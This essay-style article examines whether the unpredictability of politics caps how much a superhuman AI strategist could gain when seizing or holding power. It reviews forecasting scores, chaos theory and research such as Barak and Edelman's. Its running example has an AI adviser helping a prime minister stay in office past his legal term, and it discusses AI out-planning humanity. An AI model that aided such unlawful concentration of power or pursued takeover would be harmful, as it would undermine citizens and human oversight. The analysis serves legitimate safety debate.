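# How far the unpredictability of politics limits what a superhuman strategist could achieve

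## What is the argument that unpredictability limits strategic skill?

Strategic intelligence here means skill at choosing actions that serve distant political goals, not the work of spy agencies. Machines overtook the best human chess players in the 1990s, and some writers on AI expect them to overtake the best human strategists too. A person advised by such a system might then seize power and hold it unchecked. Other writers make the ceiling argument, which holds that unpredictability limits what better strategic intelligence can achieve, however great it is. They argue that politics becomes unpredictable so quickly that even a superhuman planner would gain little from planning further ahead.

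Suppose a prime minister wants to stay in office after his legal term ends, and he can get away with only one bold move this month. He can put a loyal general in command of the army or have a friend buy the country's largest broadcaster. He asks his adviser, an AI system, which move will leave him stronger in five years. The general may keep the army under control for two years and then decide to take power himself. The broadcaster may lose its audience to a technology that hasn't been invented yet. If the adviser can predict such consequences five years ahead, its advice is very useful. If the likely outcomes of the two moves become impossible to tell apart after eighteen months, the adviser can tell him little more about year five than he could learn from a history book, and a cleverer adviser would do no better.

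### How forecasters measure what they know

A forecaster who knows nothing particular about a case can still use the base rate, which is how often events of that kind happen. If general strikes shut the capital in one country out of five in a typical year, the sensible forecast for a country about which one knows nothing else is 20%. Forecasters show skill when they do better than the base rate. The usual measure is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed for weather forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for someone who answers 50% to every question.

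Suppose that two analysts, Anna and Boris, answer three questions about the prime minister's coming year.

| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared gap | Boris | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the junior coalition party walk out? | Yes (1) | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Will the constitutional court annul his decree? | No (0) | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Will a general strike shut the capital? | No (0) | 10% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.49 |
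| **Brier score** | | | **0.047** | | **0.168** |

Boris came closer on two questions out of three but still lost by a wide margin, because squaring the errors gives a confident miss much more weight. Three questions are too few to show much about either forecaster. Over several hundred, one could also check their calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities match the frequency of events. If Anna is well calibrated, about 70% of the events to which she gave a 70% chance should have happened. But someone who gives every country a 20% chance of a general strike every year would be perfectly calibrated if strikes happened at that rate, and still be unable to tell a calm country from one on the brink.

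Irreducible error is the error that would remain even with the best possible reasoning from the available information. In an invented example, unions are restless in fifty countries, where the true chance of a general strike next year is 35%, and calm in fifty others, where it is 5%. A forecaster who says 20% for every country gets an average Brier score of 0.16. An ideal forecaster, who knows which country is which and says exactly 35% or 5%, gets 0.1375. Nobody with the same information can get a lower score on average, because an event with a 35% chance sometimes happens and sometimes doesn't. For the fifth year from now, today's facts might separate the two groups only as 22% against 18%, since restless unions may have settled by then and calm ones may have become restless. The ideal score is then 0.1596, only 0.0004 better than the score from using the base rate. The prediction horizon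 is the time beyond which forecasts of an event do no better than its base rate, and in this example it is about five years.

*On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026) gives the general form of this result, using a logarithmic score instead of Brier's. A forecaster's expected loss is the sum of two parts: the uncertainty about the future that remains given the available information, written H(Y | I), and a penalty for the distance between the forecaster's probabilities and the true ones. Better reasoning reduces only the penalty. The most anyone can gain over the base rate is therefore H(Y) − H(Y | I), the amount by which the available information reduces uncertainty about the future. When that amount is close to zero, even a perfect method barely beats the base rate. A companion paper, *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026), extends the near-zero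 case to other ways of scoring.

Predictability does not always fade smoothly as forecasts look further ahead. In one of Catt's examples, a series with a yearly cycle, the available gain is 0.14 units at one month, almost nothing at six months, and 0.49 at twelve. Politics also follows calendars, so a planner may know more about an election season four years away than about the months before it.

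The other qualification is that error is only ever irreducible given a certain body of information, as Yan and Rahal (2024) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*. If the prime minister bugs the union headquarters, the countries at 35% may turn out to include some at 90% and some at 10%, and some of the error that looked like pure chance disappears. Yan and Rahal accept that some outcomes may be truly random, and that the random share grows as forecasts look further ahead. It is easier, for example, to predict how someone will vote at the next election than three elections from now. But nobody can measure that share directly, so in their view nobody can know how close current forecasts are to the best possible ones.

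### The argument in steps

With these terms the ceiling argument runs as follows.

1. Forecasts of political events get worse as the events lie further ahead, and at some horizon the best possible forecast does no better than the base rate.
2. Better reasoning removes only the error that comes from poor reasoning. It leaves the irreducible error where it was.
3. Skilled people with ordinary tools already come close to the best possible forecasts on the questions that matter in politics.
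4. A strategist can choose the better of two plans only as far as he can foresee where each one leads.
5. Seizing power and keeping it takes plans that run over years.
6. So a planner with far more than human strategic intelligence would have little advantage over capable human rivals in a contest for power.

Few writers set out all six steps, and they rely on different ones. Sotala (2017), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, found the idea in essays by Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016). In Sotala's summary, a mind looking further ahead in an unpredictable world must work through so many more possibilities that the resources it needs grow exponentially, while noise accumulates in its models. Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, argues in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that any present state of affairs can lead to several futures.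 He expects social prediction to stay less accurate than weather forecasting because governments react to one another's moves, whereas the weather does not change when people carry umbrellas. He applies this to artificial general intelligence as well as to current systems.

### Barak and Edelman: skill pays most at middle distances

The fullest statement of the argument is *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a November 2022 essay by two computer scientists, Barak and Edelman. It responds to the fear that an AI system with aims of its own could defeat humanity by out-planning it. Barak and Edelman accept that AI will far surpass people in many fields and that someone may build a system able to make plans over years, but they dispute that such a system would dominate. Its human opponents would have AI tools for short-term work, meaning work that can be judged on its own merits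 when it is done, such as a bridge design or a piece of software. Nobody can assess a long-term strategy with confidence until someone has carried it out. The relevant contest is therefore between, for example, two firms that both have AI engineers, where one has a human chief executive and the other has an AI in charge.

The central claim is that information-processing skill brings diminishing returns as the forecasting horizon lengthens. In the near term, forecast error is low and modest skill is enough, so a brilliant forecaster has little advantage over a competent one. Further out, uncertainty grows and the best possible forecast takes more skill and data, so sophisticated models beat simple ones by a wide margin. Further still, error levels off at that of a simple heuristic, such as "about the usual rate" or "much as last year". The best available forecast is then one that almost anyone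 can make, so the brilliant forecaster's advantage is small again.

Their main example is weather. Heavy computation improves forecasts for days or weeks ahead, but beyond that forecasts drift back towards the seasonal average, and they think macroeconomic forecasting behaves similarly. They also cite the advice of Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran large studies of political forecasting, to spend effort on questions of middling difficulty and skip those that are either easy or impossible to predict. They call large social systems "chaotic", which a footnote says means only that small differences at the start matter greatly later on, not that the systems meet the full mathematical definition.

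Barak and Edelman therefore contrast two kinds of help. An AI adviser proposes a decision, such as selling at a loss now, and explains how it will improve something people can check, such as market share. An AI chief executive would pursue a strategy with no such explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify, and the board of directors would have to follow it blindly for years. They see little or no evidence that strategies of this second kind work outside games, because in the real world an unforeseen event upsets the plan after a few steps. Their view implies that AI could draft the prime minister's decrees, model the next vote and find the weak points in the opposition's lawsuit, but would not have a hidden ten-step route to permanent rule that opponents with their own AI lawyers and pollsters could not match.

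Barak and Edelman cite one piece of evidence about people, a Swedish study that compared men's cognitive test scores at military enlistment with the jobs they later held. Doctors averaged about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean and economists about 1. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6, though those chief executives earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if raw processing power decided success in long-range leadership, leaders would come from the top tenth of a percent, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. They answer the objection that there is more to intelligence than test scores by arguing that the tests are a fair proxy for processing large amounts of information quickly, which is the ability in which they expect AI to excel. Their inference is a long extrapolation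 from differences among Swedish men to a machine outside the human range.

They conclude that AI has a "sweet spot" at horizons that are not too long. They present these claims as more likely true than false, but not proven. They also expect AI to give valuable analysis to the people who make long-term decisions.

### Narayanan and Kapoor: people are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They focus less on the shape of the error curve than on how much room there is above human performance, which they say varies from task to task. Chess leaves a lot of room because it rewards long chains of fast calculation, and people are slow. A grandmaster who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than play whatever the program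 suggests. They think few real tasks are like this. In many others, the outcome depends heavily on chance, the irreducible error is high, and human performance is, in their words, "essentially near that limit".

They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two such tasks, both of which would matter to anyone plotting to take over a state. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading people to act against their own interests. They admit that the forecasting prediction is imprecise, since it is unclear how much allowance to make for small human failings like poor calibration. A machine that won merely by stating 70% where people habitually say 80% might not count as evidence against it. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models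 have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems now roughly equal people selected for top accuracy. The prediction allows for parity but not for a clear and lasting machine lead.

Their confidence about the limit is not based on a measurement. A year earlier, *Limits to prediction* (Salganik and Narayanan, 2024), a reading for a Princeton course, listed mechanisms that keep social outcomes hard to predict regardless of computing power, such as small differences growing into large ones, people acting strategically to upset expectations, and there being too few historical cases to learn from. Salganik and Narayanan reported that in the previous edition of the course they had hoped to quantify irreducible error but had not succeeded.

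### Three claims that often travel together

The ceiling argument needs three claims to be true. The limit claim is that political prediction has a limit that no amount of intelligence can remove (steps 1 and 2). The nearness claim is that people are already close to that limit (step 3). The power claim is that a limit on prediction is also a limit on power (steps 4 and 5). Writers easily confuse these claims, but each could be true while the other two were false.

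Sotala objects to the earlier versions of the argument that limits to prediction may be real without humans being "particularly close" to them. Weather forecasters in 1950 were far from the limit on how far ahead anyone could forecast, as decades of improvement have shown, and politics could be in the same position now. A limit on prediction also does not imply a limit on power. A casino makes money without being able to predict a single spin of the wheel, and a ruler who can correct his course every week may not need a five-year forecast.

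People may forecast about as well as is possible even where politics is predictable. Any informed person can say whether the ruling party will win next month's election in a one-party state, and a machine cannot do better because the question is easy. A machine that forecasts only as well as its human rivals could also still beat them by acting faster or by running a thousand negotiations at once, in which case being near the limit on prediction is little guide to who ends up with power. Whether people are near that limit in geopolitics is disputed. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) sets out the case that they are, using a 2010 study that Daniel Reeves co-wrote, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and film takings by only 3 to 6%. Its author, Scott Alexander, nevertheless gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far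 beyond the best human forecasters.

The power claim, finally, concerns how foresight contributes to political success. Someone could believe that success depends entirely on seeing further ahead than one's rivals, and also that a sufficiently intelligent planner could see as far ahead as it liked. For that person, the link between prediction and power is a reason to fear such a planner. The link could also hold if foresight has a limit far above human ability. If the best human strategists can see one year ahead and the limit is four years, a superhuman planner could still see three years further than any human rival before reaching it.

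## Is politics chaotic in the technical sense?

Barak and Edelman call large social systems chaotic only in a loose sense. In mathematics the word has an exact meaning, and a formula gives how far ahead anyone could predict a chaotic system. If politics were chaotic in that sense, and someone had measured how chaotic it was, the limit claim would follow from the formula.

A chaotic system shows sensitive dependence, which means that two copies that start in almost the same state soon end up in very different ones. On average, the gap between them grows exponentially, at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent, λ. A chaotic system is also bounded, so its values stay within a fixed range. Two savings accounts that start a cent apart and earn the same interest also drift apart exponentially, but they aren't chaotic, because their balances keep growing and are easy to calculate years ahead. McCaffrey,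 Ellner and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the Lyapunov Exponent of a Chaotic System With Nonparametric Regression*, describe a positive λ as the defining feature of chaos in bounded systems.

Chaos doesn't require randomness. Suppose a government's arms spending, as a share of the most it could afford, follows a fixed rule: next year's share is 4 × this year's share × (1 − this year's share). Low spending alarms the generals, so it rises, and very high spending empties the treasury, so it collapses. One analyst starts from this year's true share, 30%, and another from a slightly wrong one, 30.1%.

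| Year | Forecast from 30% | Forecast from 30.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 53.8% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 25.8% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 71.9% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 62.0% |

The second analyst's forecast looks accurate for six years but is worthless by year ten, although he knows the rule perfectly and made only one tiny error. With a multiplier of 2.8 instead of 4, the same rule is easy to predict because spending settles at about 64% from almost any starting point. Faber and Koppelaar (1995), in *Chaos Theory and Social Science*, describe how, as the multiplier rises, the values first settle, then alternate between two levels, then run through longer cycles, and finally become chaotic. In this rule, chaos begins at a multiplier of about 3.57. Telling whether a political process is chaotic therefore requires measuring how strongly it reacts as well as knowing its form.

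### What better measurement buys

If the starting error is δ, the error after a time t is about δ × e^(λt). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate, Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

In the arms example λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 a year, so errors double every year on average. An analyst who starts with an error of 0.1 points and can tolerate 25 has a horizon of ln(250)/0.69, or about eight years, which agrees with the table. If he measures this year's spending a thousand times more precisely, his horizon grows by ten years, to eighteen, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. In any chaotic system, a thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the horizon by about ten doubling times, and a millionfold improvement extends it by about twenty.

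How much further ahead better measurement lets a strategist forecast depends on how quickly errors double. A thousandfold improvement in precision offsets about ten doublings. If errors in judging a cabinet's loyalty double every week, that gives the prime minister's adviser about ten extra weeks. If they double every six months, it gives him about five extra years. So the fact that the forecast range grows only logarithmically with precision doesn't by itself show that a superhuman planner would gain little.

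*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) considers a ball on a frictionless table with three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 cm, set at least L = 5 cm apart. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d. Because the bumper is curved, the ball meets its surface at an angle that is wrong by at least d/R. The bounce doubles that error, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it reaches the next bumper, it is off course by at least 2L/R × d, which is five times the original error.

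After twelve bounces the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) has become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so a ball that should have hit one in the middle may miss it completely. Aiming more precisely can't help much, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's velocity less certain the more exactly its position is fixed. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball for more than twelve bounces, though a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might be better than people at predicting eight. Someone who could aim only to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, a thousand times the width of an atom, could still predict seven. Expert players mostly avoid the problem by catching the ball on a flipper and shooting it up a ramp that brings it back.

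In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn (2020) claimed that, in general, exponential gains in knowledge may bring only linear gains in foresight. He took a simple chaotic rule, in which each new value is the previous value squared, minus 1.9, and counted the steps until a forecast was more than 50% out. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely delayed that point from step 49 to step 74. For three bodies moving under gravity, improving the precision from an atom's width to 10⁻³⁵ m, about the smallest length with any physical meaning, increased how far ahead their motion could be forecast by a factor of 5.6. He concluded that superintelligent machines might be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning.

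This conclusion is stronger than his experiments support. They start from measurements accurate to the width of an atom, and political analysts have never had comparable precision. Suppose an analyst's estimate of how many officers would obey an illegal order is off by 20 points, and he can tolerate an error of 50. He can predict only 1.3 doubling times ahead. If a better adviser cuts the initial error to 2 points, the horizon becomes 4.6 doubling times, three and a half times as long. Logarithmic returns can therefore be large for someone who starts with a rough estimate, even though they are small for someone who already measures very precisely. Guinn concedes that small leads matter, since a trading program that predicts five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate a market.

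The horizon formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the laws that govern the system. *The prediction of future from the past* distinguishes this case, where chaos is the main limit, from the case where people have only a record of past behaviour. Politics is an example of the second case. Much of the error in political forecasts may come from bad theories about voters and generals, and a planner with better theories could remove that part of the error without more precise measurements.

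Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, drew a more careful conclusion than Guinn's. They argue that many predictions about a chaotic system leave little room to improve on human ability, because even a superintelligence could not make them reliably. A companion page, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), applies this to Barak and Edelman's argument. It agrees that chaos lowers the benefit of each extra unit of intelligence, but adds that good rules of thumb for a chaotic system are themselves hard to find, and that many things people do badly are not chaotic at all. It therefore considers it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter objected, much as Sotala had, that a machine could be far from omniscient and still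 far more capable than people. Others pointed out that an agent can steer a system it cannot predict, which is a separate matter from how far ahead it can predict.

### Chaotic models of arms races and great powers

In 1984 the physicist Alvin Saperstein published the best-known attempt to apply chaos to international politics. He started from Lewis Fry Richardson's model of arms races, a pair of equations in which each country arms in response to the other. Richardson's equations were linear, so a small change in the inputs made a proportionate change in the result. Saperstein made them nonlinear, like the spending rule above. He suggested that war breaks out when an arms race passes from predictable to chaotic, because leaders can then no longer foresee the effects of their actions.

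*The Evolution of Nonlinear Dynamics in Political Science and Public Administration* (Kiel, 2001) describes one of Saperstein's later models. Each year a country buys arms in proportion to the amount by which its rival's stock exceeds its own. Saperstein called the constant of proportionality the "fear and loathing" coefficient. Purchases stop at the limit of what the economy can bear, and a country that is ahead lets its stock run down. Saperstein ran the equations for a hundred steps from arbitrary starting values and calculated Lyapunov exponents from the output. Larger coefficients produced a larger region of instability. He reasoned that democracies share more information about their intentions and so fear each other less, and concluded that a world with more autocracies would be more prone to war.

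Those exponents describe real arms races only if the equations do, and the evidence for that is very thin. Faber and Koppelaar examined the test in Saperstein's 1984 article, which used the military spending of France, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Italy shortly before the Second World War. Saperstein estimated twelve equations, each from only two observations. Almost any equation can be made to fit two observations, which leaves none to check it against. Ten of the equations were stable, one (for Soviet spending in response to Italy's) alternated between two levels, and one (for Soviet spending in response to Germany's) was chaotic. Saperstein also never checked whether chaotic arms races lead to war more often than stable ones. Faber and Koppelaar add that researchers disagreed about whether arms races of any kind make war more likely.

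Saperstein himself claimed little more than this. He ended the 1984 article by leaving open how well his model matched real arms races, and in *Chaos As A Tool For Exploring Questions of International Security* he described his models as "not empirically founded". Faber and Koppelaar report that a 1989 refinement by Siegfried Grossmann and Gottfried Mayer-Kress showed a sharper jump into chaos. In *Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (1997), complicated behaviour arose only when neither country had an absolute advantage over the other in its arms and its ability to pay for them. This is an interesting idea about evenly matched rivals, but the paper shows it only for a model.

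In the early 1990s the political scientist Diana Richards tried to bring in longer records. She adapted a statistical test for chaos to political data and proposed a chaotic model of power concentration, the degree to which a few leading states hold most of the world's military strength. Historians have compiled yearly figures for the great navies from 1494 onwards, which gives such a study about five hundred observations, far more than Saperstein had. But over those five centuries the ships changed from wooden sailing vessels to nuclear submarines, and most of the states that owned them changed too. If such a series looks chaotic, the cause could be a single chaotic process or a succession of different processes disturbed by chance.

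Nonlinear political models need not be chaotic. Kiel describes a 1982 model by Robert Huckfeldt and colleagues in which two government agencies compete for money. It has nine possible resting points, ranging from the abolition of both agencies to a steady division of the budget. The starting position can determine which one the system reaches, but once the system reaches a resting point, it stays there.

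### Why nobody can measure the exponent

Calculating a political horizon from the formula requires estimating λ from real data. Political data series are short and noisy, and they come from a world that keeps changing. Each of these would be a serious problem by itself.

Estimating the Lyapunov exponent λ requires a record long enough for the system to return many times to almost the same state, so that we can measure how quickly similar situations drift apart. The number of observations needed rises steeply with the number of independent quantities involved. *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited* (Bradley and Kantz, 2015) cites a suggested minimum of 42^D observations just to estimate D, the system's effective number of dimensions. That is 1,764 observations for two dimensions and 74,088 for three. By comparison, the United States held 60 presidential elections between 1789 and 2024.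 Bradley and Kantz consider estimates of dimension fairly robust, but they call estimates of Lyapunov exponents "unstable" because they can change greatly with the length of the record, the noise and the algorithm's settings.

Newer methods need less data, but only in favourable conditions. Velichko, Belyaev and Boriskov (2025), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Largest Lyapunov Exponents*, trained a machine-learning model to forecast a series and estimated the exponent from how quickly its errors grew as it forecast further ahead. The method needed only 450 observations, but the series came from four simple one-variable rules that never changed. It worked well when the noise was no more than about 3% of the size of the signal and failed above roughly 4.5%. An opinion poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If a leader's true approval typically strays 10 points from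 its average, that noise is 16% of the signal, more than three times the level at which the method failed.

The method also requires stationarity, meaning that the process behaves the same way throughout the record. The process changes when a country extends the vote, adopts a new electoral system or acquires television. A period short enough for the rules to have stayed the same provides too few observations, and a longer one mixes several systems.

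Noise also makes chaos hard to detect, because a random process can look just like a chaotic one. With perfect data, an analyst could plot each year's arms spending against the next year's, and the chaotic rule above would show up as a clean curve. Faber and Koppelaar point out that chance events and measurement errors scatter the points until the analyst can no longer tell a nonlinear rule from a straight line with random disturbances. According to *Testing for Chaos in Deterministic Systems with Noise*, any numerical test for chaos in theory needs unlimited noiseless data to be valid. AI Impacts' survey of the evidence, *Chaos in Humans* (2023), disclaims expertise on society and says only that both chaotic and non-chaotic behaviour seem plausible. Its clearest example of chaos among groups of people is road traffic.

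None of this shows that politics is predictable, because a process can be unpredictable without being chaotic if new shocks keep arriving from outside. If a prime minister's approval moves up or down by about one point a month for unrelated reasons, after 25 months it will typically be five points from where it began. Measuring today's approval more precisely doesn't improve that forecast at all. This is worse for a planner than chaos, where more precise measurement at least improves forecasts slowly. The planner can do better only by foreseeing the shocks themselves, such as a scandal that a minister is hiding or a shortage of grain.

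Bradley and Kantz, however, give an example of a system that looks less predictable than it is. A record of daily temperatures at one place, with the normal seasonal pattern removed, looks like mostly random variation, and a forecaster with only this record could predict little. Models of the whole atmosphere do much better, because the apparent randomness comes from measuring a huge system with one thermometer. Election results and approval ratings may be equally narrow measurements of politics, and a planner with secret information might find order that they don't show.

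### Voting cycles and the sizes of wars

Two other results sometimes appear in discussions of political chaos, although neither concerns the growth of small errors.

In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey published what became known as the chaos theorem, which concerns committees that choose between policies by majority vote. When the policies differ on more than one issue, usually no policy can defeat every other. McKelvey showed that someone who controls the order of votes can then lead the committee from any starting policy to any other through a series of majority decisions, provided that members always vote for whichever of two options they prefer.

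A simpler case shows how such cycles arise. Three regions, A, B and C, are dividing 100 million euros, and A and B have agreed to take 50 each. C proposes 60 for A and 40 for itself. A and C both gain, so this passes. C then proposes 10 for B and 90 for itself, and B and C vote for it. Next, A and B vote to return to 50 each, and the cycle can start again. At every stage, a majority prefers the new plan to the old one.

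This makes the outcome hard to predict for anyone who doesn't know the agenda, but not because a tiny initial error grows with time. Whoever sets the agenda can work out the result exactly. A prime minister who controls his parliament's timetable can exploit this if he knows the members' preferences and plans a few votes ahead, and he doesn't need a five-year forecast. In real parliaments, committees and rules of procedure limit this opportunity, and members who see where the sequence of votes is heading can vote against an option they would otherwise support.

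The sizes of wars limit prediction in a different way. Richardson found that they follow a power law, with many small wars, fewer large ones and a handful of enormous ones. They don't cluster around a typical size as human heights do, where nobody is ten times as tall as the average. In a 2018 study of wars between states since 1823, Aaron Clauset estimated that, among large wars, a little under a third as many exceed a given death toll when that toll is raised tenfold. With a distribution like this, the average death toll of past wars is a poor guide to future ones, because one new war could kill more people than all the others in the record together.

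Cederman (2001), in *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size*, compared the pattern in war sizes to that of earthquakes and said it still needed a theory to explain it. He proposed a computer model of war and state formation based on the physics of sandpiles. When grains fall one by one onto a pile, most disturb little, but occasionally one sets off an avalanche, even though it is no different from the rest. If wars work this way, we can learn little about how large a war will become by examining the incident that starts it. Cederman's model reproduced the power law, which shows that his explanation is possible but doesn't prove it, because other processes can produce the same curve.

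There is no prediction horizon in this case, because the size of a war that begins tomorrow is as uncertain as the size of one that begins in twenty years. A ruler who plans a short border war to rally his supporters faces a small chance of catastrophe, and no amount of past data would let him estimate that chance well. Rare, huge events also make it hard to tell whether the world is changing. Clauset calculated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out clearly from the earlier pattern.

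### Weather and climate

Even if politics were chaotic in the strict sense, some things about it could remain predictable far ahead. Heninger and Johnson estimate that weather simulations do worse than the seasonal average after about ten days. The average remains a good forecast after that, so we can predict that ten years from now July in Madrid will be hotter than January, even though we can't predict whether it will rain there on a given day that July.

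The invented arms race works the same way. After ten years, nobody who started with an error of 0.1 points can say what the government will spend. But a mathematician can show that, from almost any starting point, the government will spend less than a tenth of its maximum in about one year out of five, and more than nine-tenths just as often. If the multiplier then fell from 4 to 2.8, the mathematician could also show that the wild swings would end. So a planner who cannot predict events may still be able to predict how changing the rules will affect how often they happen.

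In politics, the best candidates for this kind of prediction are totals and averages over many separate events. If each of a hundred countries has an independent 20% chance of a general strike next year, the number of strikes will almost certainly fall between 12 and 28, although nobody can say where they will happen. The number of coup attempts worldwide in a decade might behave like this, as might national turnout or the usual swing against a government during a recession. The share of seats a party wins with a given share of the vote depends heavily on the electoral system, which is easier to know in advance than the vote. If instability came in long waves, their timing would be another candidate.

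Total deaths in war are hard to predict even in aggregate, because one war can kill more people than all the others combined. Events that spread between countries are also hard to predict. If a strike in one capital sets off strikes in others, a hundred countries behave more like a single case than a hundred separate ones. In the extreme case, there is a 20% chance that all hundred countries have a strike and an 80% chance that none does, so the average is 20 strikes a year even though no year has 20.

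Heninger and Johnson add two exceptions that matter to someone who wants to seize power. The statistics of a chaotic system may change unpredictably, or the system may have several distinct patterns of behaviour and follow one or another depending on where it starts. A country might have one pattern as a democracy, in which governments lose office every few years, and another as a dictatorship, in which they rarely do. Averages from either would be a fair guide while the country stayed in it. But the prime minister wants to know whether his country will change from one to the other, and those averages are less useful for predicting a change that will happen at most once.

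## How often do small causes decide large political outcomes?

A political outcome can depend on a small event even if politics isn't chaotic in the mathematical sense. Historians call such an outcome contingent, but they also use the word for an outcome that nobody could have foreseen, and an outcome can be one without being the other. Suppose a government survives a confidence motion by one vote because an opposition member is in hospital with appendicitis. The member's absence decided the result, but the government's whip had counted heads the night before and knew the result in advance. Now suppose a government falls because the country's banks are secretly insolvent. The collapse surprises almost everyone, but no small event decided it, since any of a dozen creditors could have started the bank run.

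Contingency here means only that a large outcome depended on a small event that could easily have gone differently. If someone could have foreseen the small event, such as a wrong turn or a lost letter, the story doesn't support the argument that unpredictability limits what a superhuman strategist could achieve.

### When the bullet misses

People retell stories of small events changing history because they are dramatic, so the stories are a poor guide to how often small events matter. In *Hit or Miss?* (2007), Jones and Olken looked for a fairer sample by searching three American newspapers for every attempt to assassinate a national leader between 1875 and 2004. They left out coups, as well as plots that the authorities uncovered before anyone acted. Of the 298 attempts they found, 59 killed the leader.

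Comparing countries before and after an assassination would be misleading, because assassins strike more often in wartime, when a country may be about to change anyway. Jones and Olken therefore took the 251 attempts in which the attacker fired the gun or set off the bomb, and compared the countries whose leader died with those whose leader lived. Both groups had the kind of politics that produces an assassin, and whether the leader survived was largely luck. In 1976, for example, a grenade bounced off the chest of Idi Amin, the ruler of Uganda, and killed several bystanders instead.

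If luck decided which assassination attempts succeeded, the successful and failed cases should have looked alike beforehand. Jones and Olken compared them on eight features, including democracy, war and the leader's age, and found a noticeable difference only in population, which is not surprising in eight comparisons. They also allowed for the type of weapon, since 31% of attempts with guns killed the leader, compared with only 7% of those with explosives.

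Autocracies were 13 percentage points more likely to have become democracies a year later if the leader died than if he survived. The gap remained after ten years but had almost vanished after twenty. In democracies, the leader's death made no measurable difference to the form of government. The margin of error for autocracies runs from about 2 to 24 points, and the one for democracies is wide enough to hide a sizeable effect in either direction.

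The results for war were weaker. Killing the leader seemed to shorten intense wars and worsen smaller ones, but neither effect was firmly established. It had no visible effect on whether a new war began.

This is the best evidence on how often an accident changes a country's politics, and it comes directly from politics rather than another field. Taken at face value, it means that in about one in eight attempts on an autocrat's life, whether the attack happened to kill the autocrat determined whether the country was a democracy the following year. In most of the others, the country would have stayed an autocracy either way. Policies, alliances and leaders may have changed much more often.

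### The same songs, different hits

History runs only once, so nobody can check whether the same starting conditions would have led to the same result. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) ran several copies of the same music market in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts started at zero.

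The songs and the mix of listeners were the same in every world, but different worlds produced different hits. Salganik and his colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose without seeing the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything else could happen. In a second experiment, they listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. The gap between hits and flops widened, and the worlds differed even more.

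This unpredictability matters for the ceiling argument because knowing more about the songs or the audience could not have removed it. The closest political equivalents are contests in which no one starts with much support and people watch what others do, such as a primary among little-known candidates or the first days of a protest. An election between two long-established parties is less similar because most voters already have a preference and each party has an organisation to defend its share of the vote. Salganik and colleagues warned against applying their results directly even to real music markets, where they expected social influence to be stronger than in the experiment.

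In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how often other users would share each of 852 million tweets containing links, using only information available before the tweet was posted. Their best model accounted for 48% of the variation in how often tweets were shared, where guessing the average every time would account for none. Nearly all of that 48% came from how widely people had shared the same user's earlier tweets. Information about the content alone accounted for less than 5%.

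To find out how much of the remaining error was due to chance, Martin and colleagues simulated cascades on an artificial network in which the forecaster knew exactly how contagious each item was. When all items were equally contagious, the best possible score was 0.93. When contagiousness varied by 15% around its average, the best possible score fell to 0.60, probably because more contagious items produce bigger and more erratic cascades. Small errors in judging contagiousness lowered the score further. They concluded that the practical limit on prediction is close to the accuracy they had achieved, and that it is probably lower in social systems with poorer data.

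That last step is doubtful for politics. Most tweets hardly spread (fewer than 3% of these cascades reached ten users), whereas armies, parties and ministries persist from day to day, which makes much of politics easy to forecast. The simulated limits also come from one simple model of contagion. And an earlier study of Twitter with less data reached only 0.34, so forecasters had more room to improve than its result might have suggested. The finding applies best to rumours and slogans. The prime minister's adviser may never be able to predict which accusation against the opposition will catch on, though it can identify accusers with large followings.

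### Palm Beach, Munich and Sarajevo

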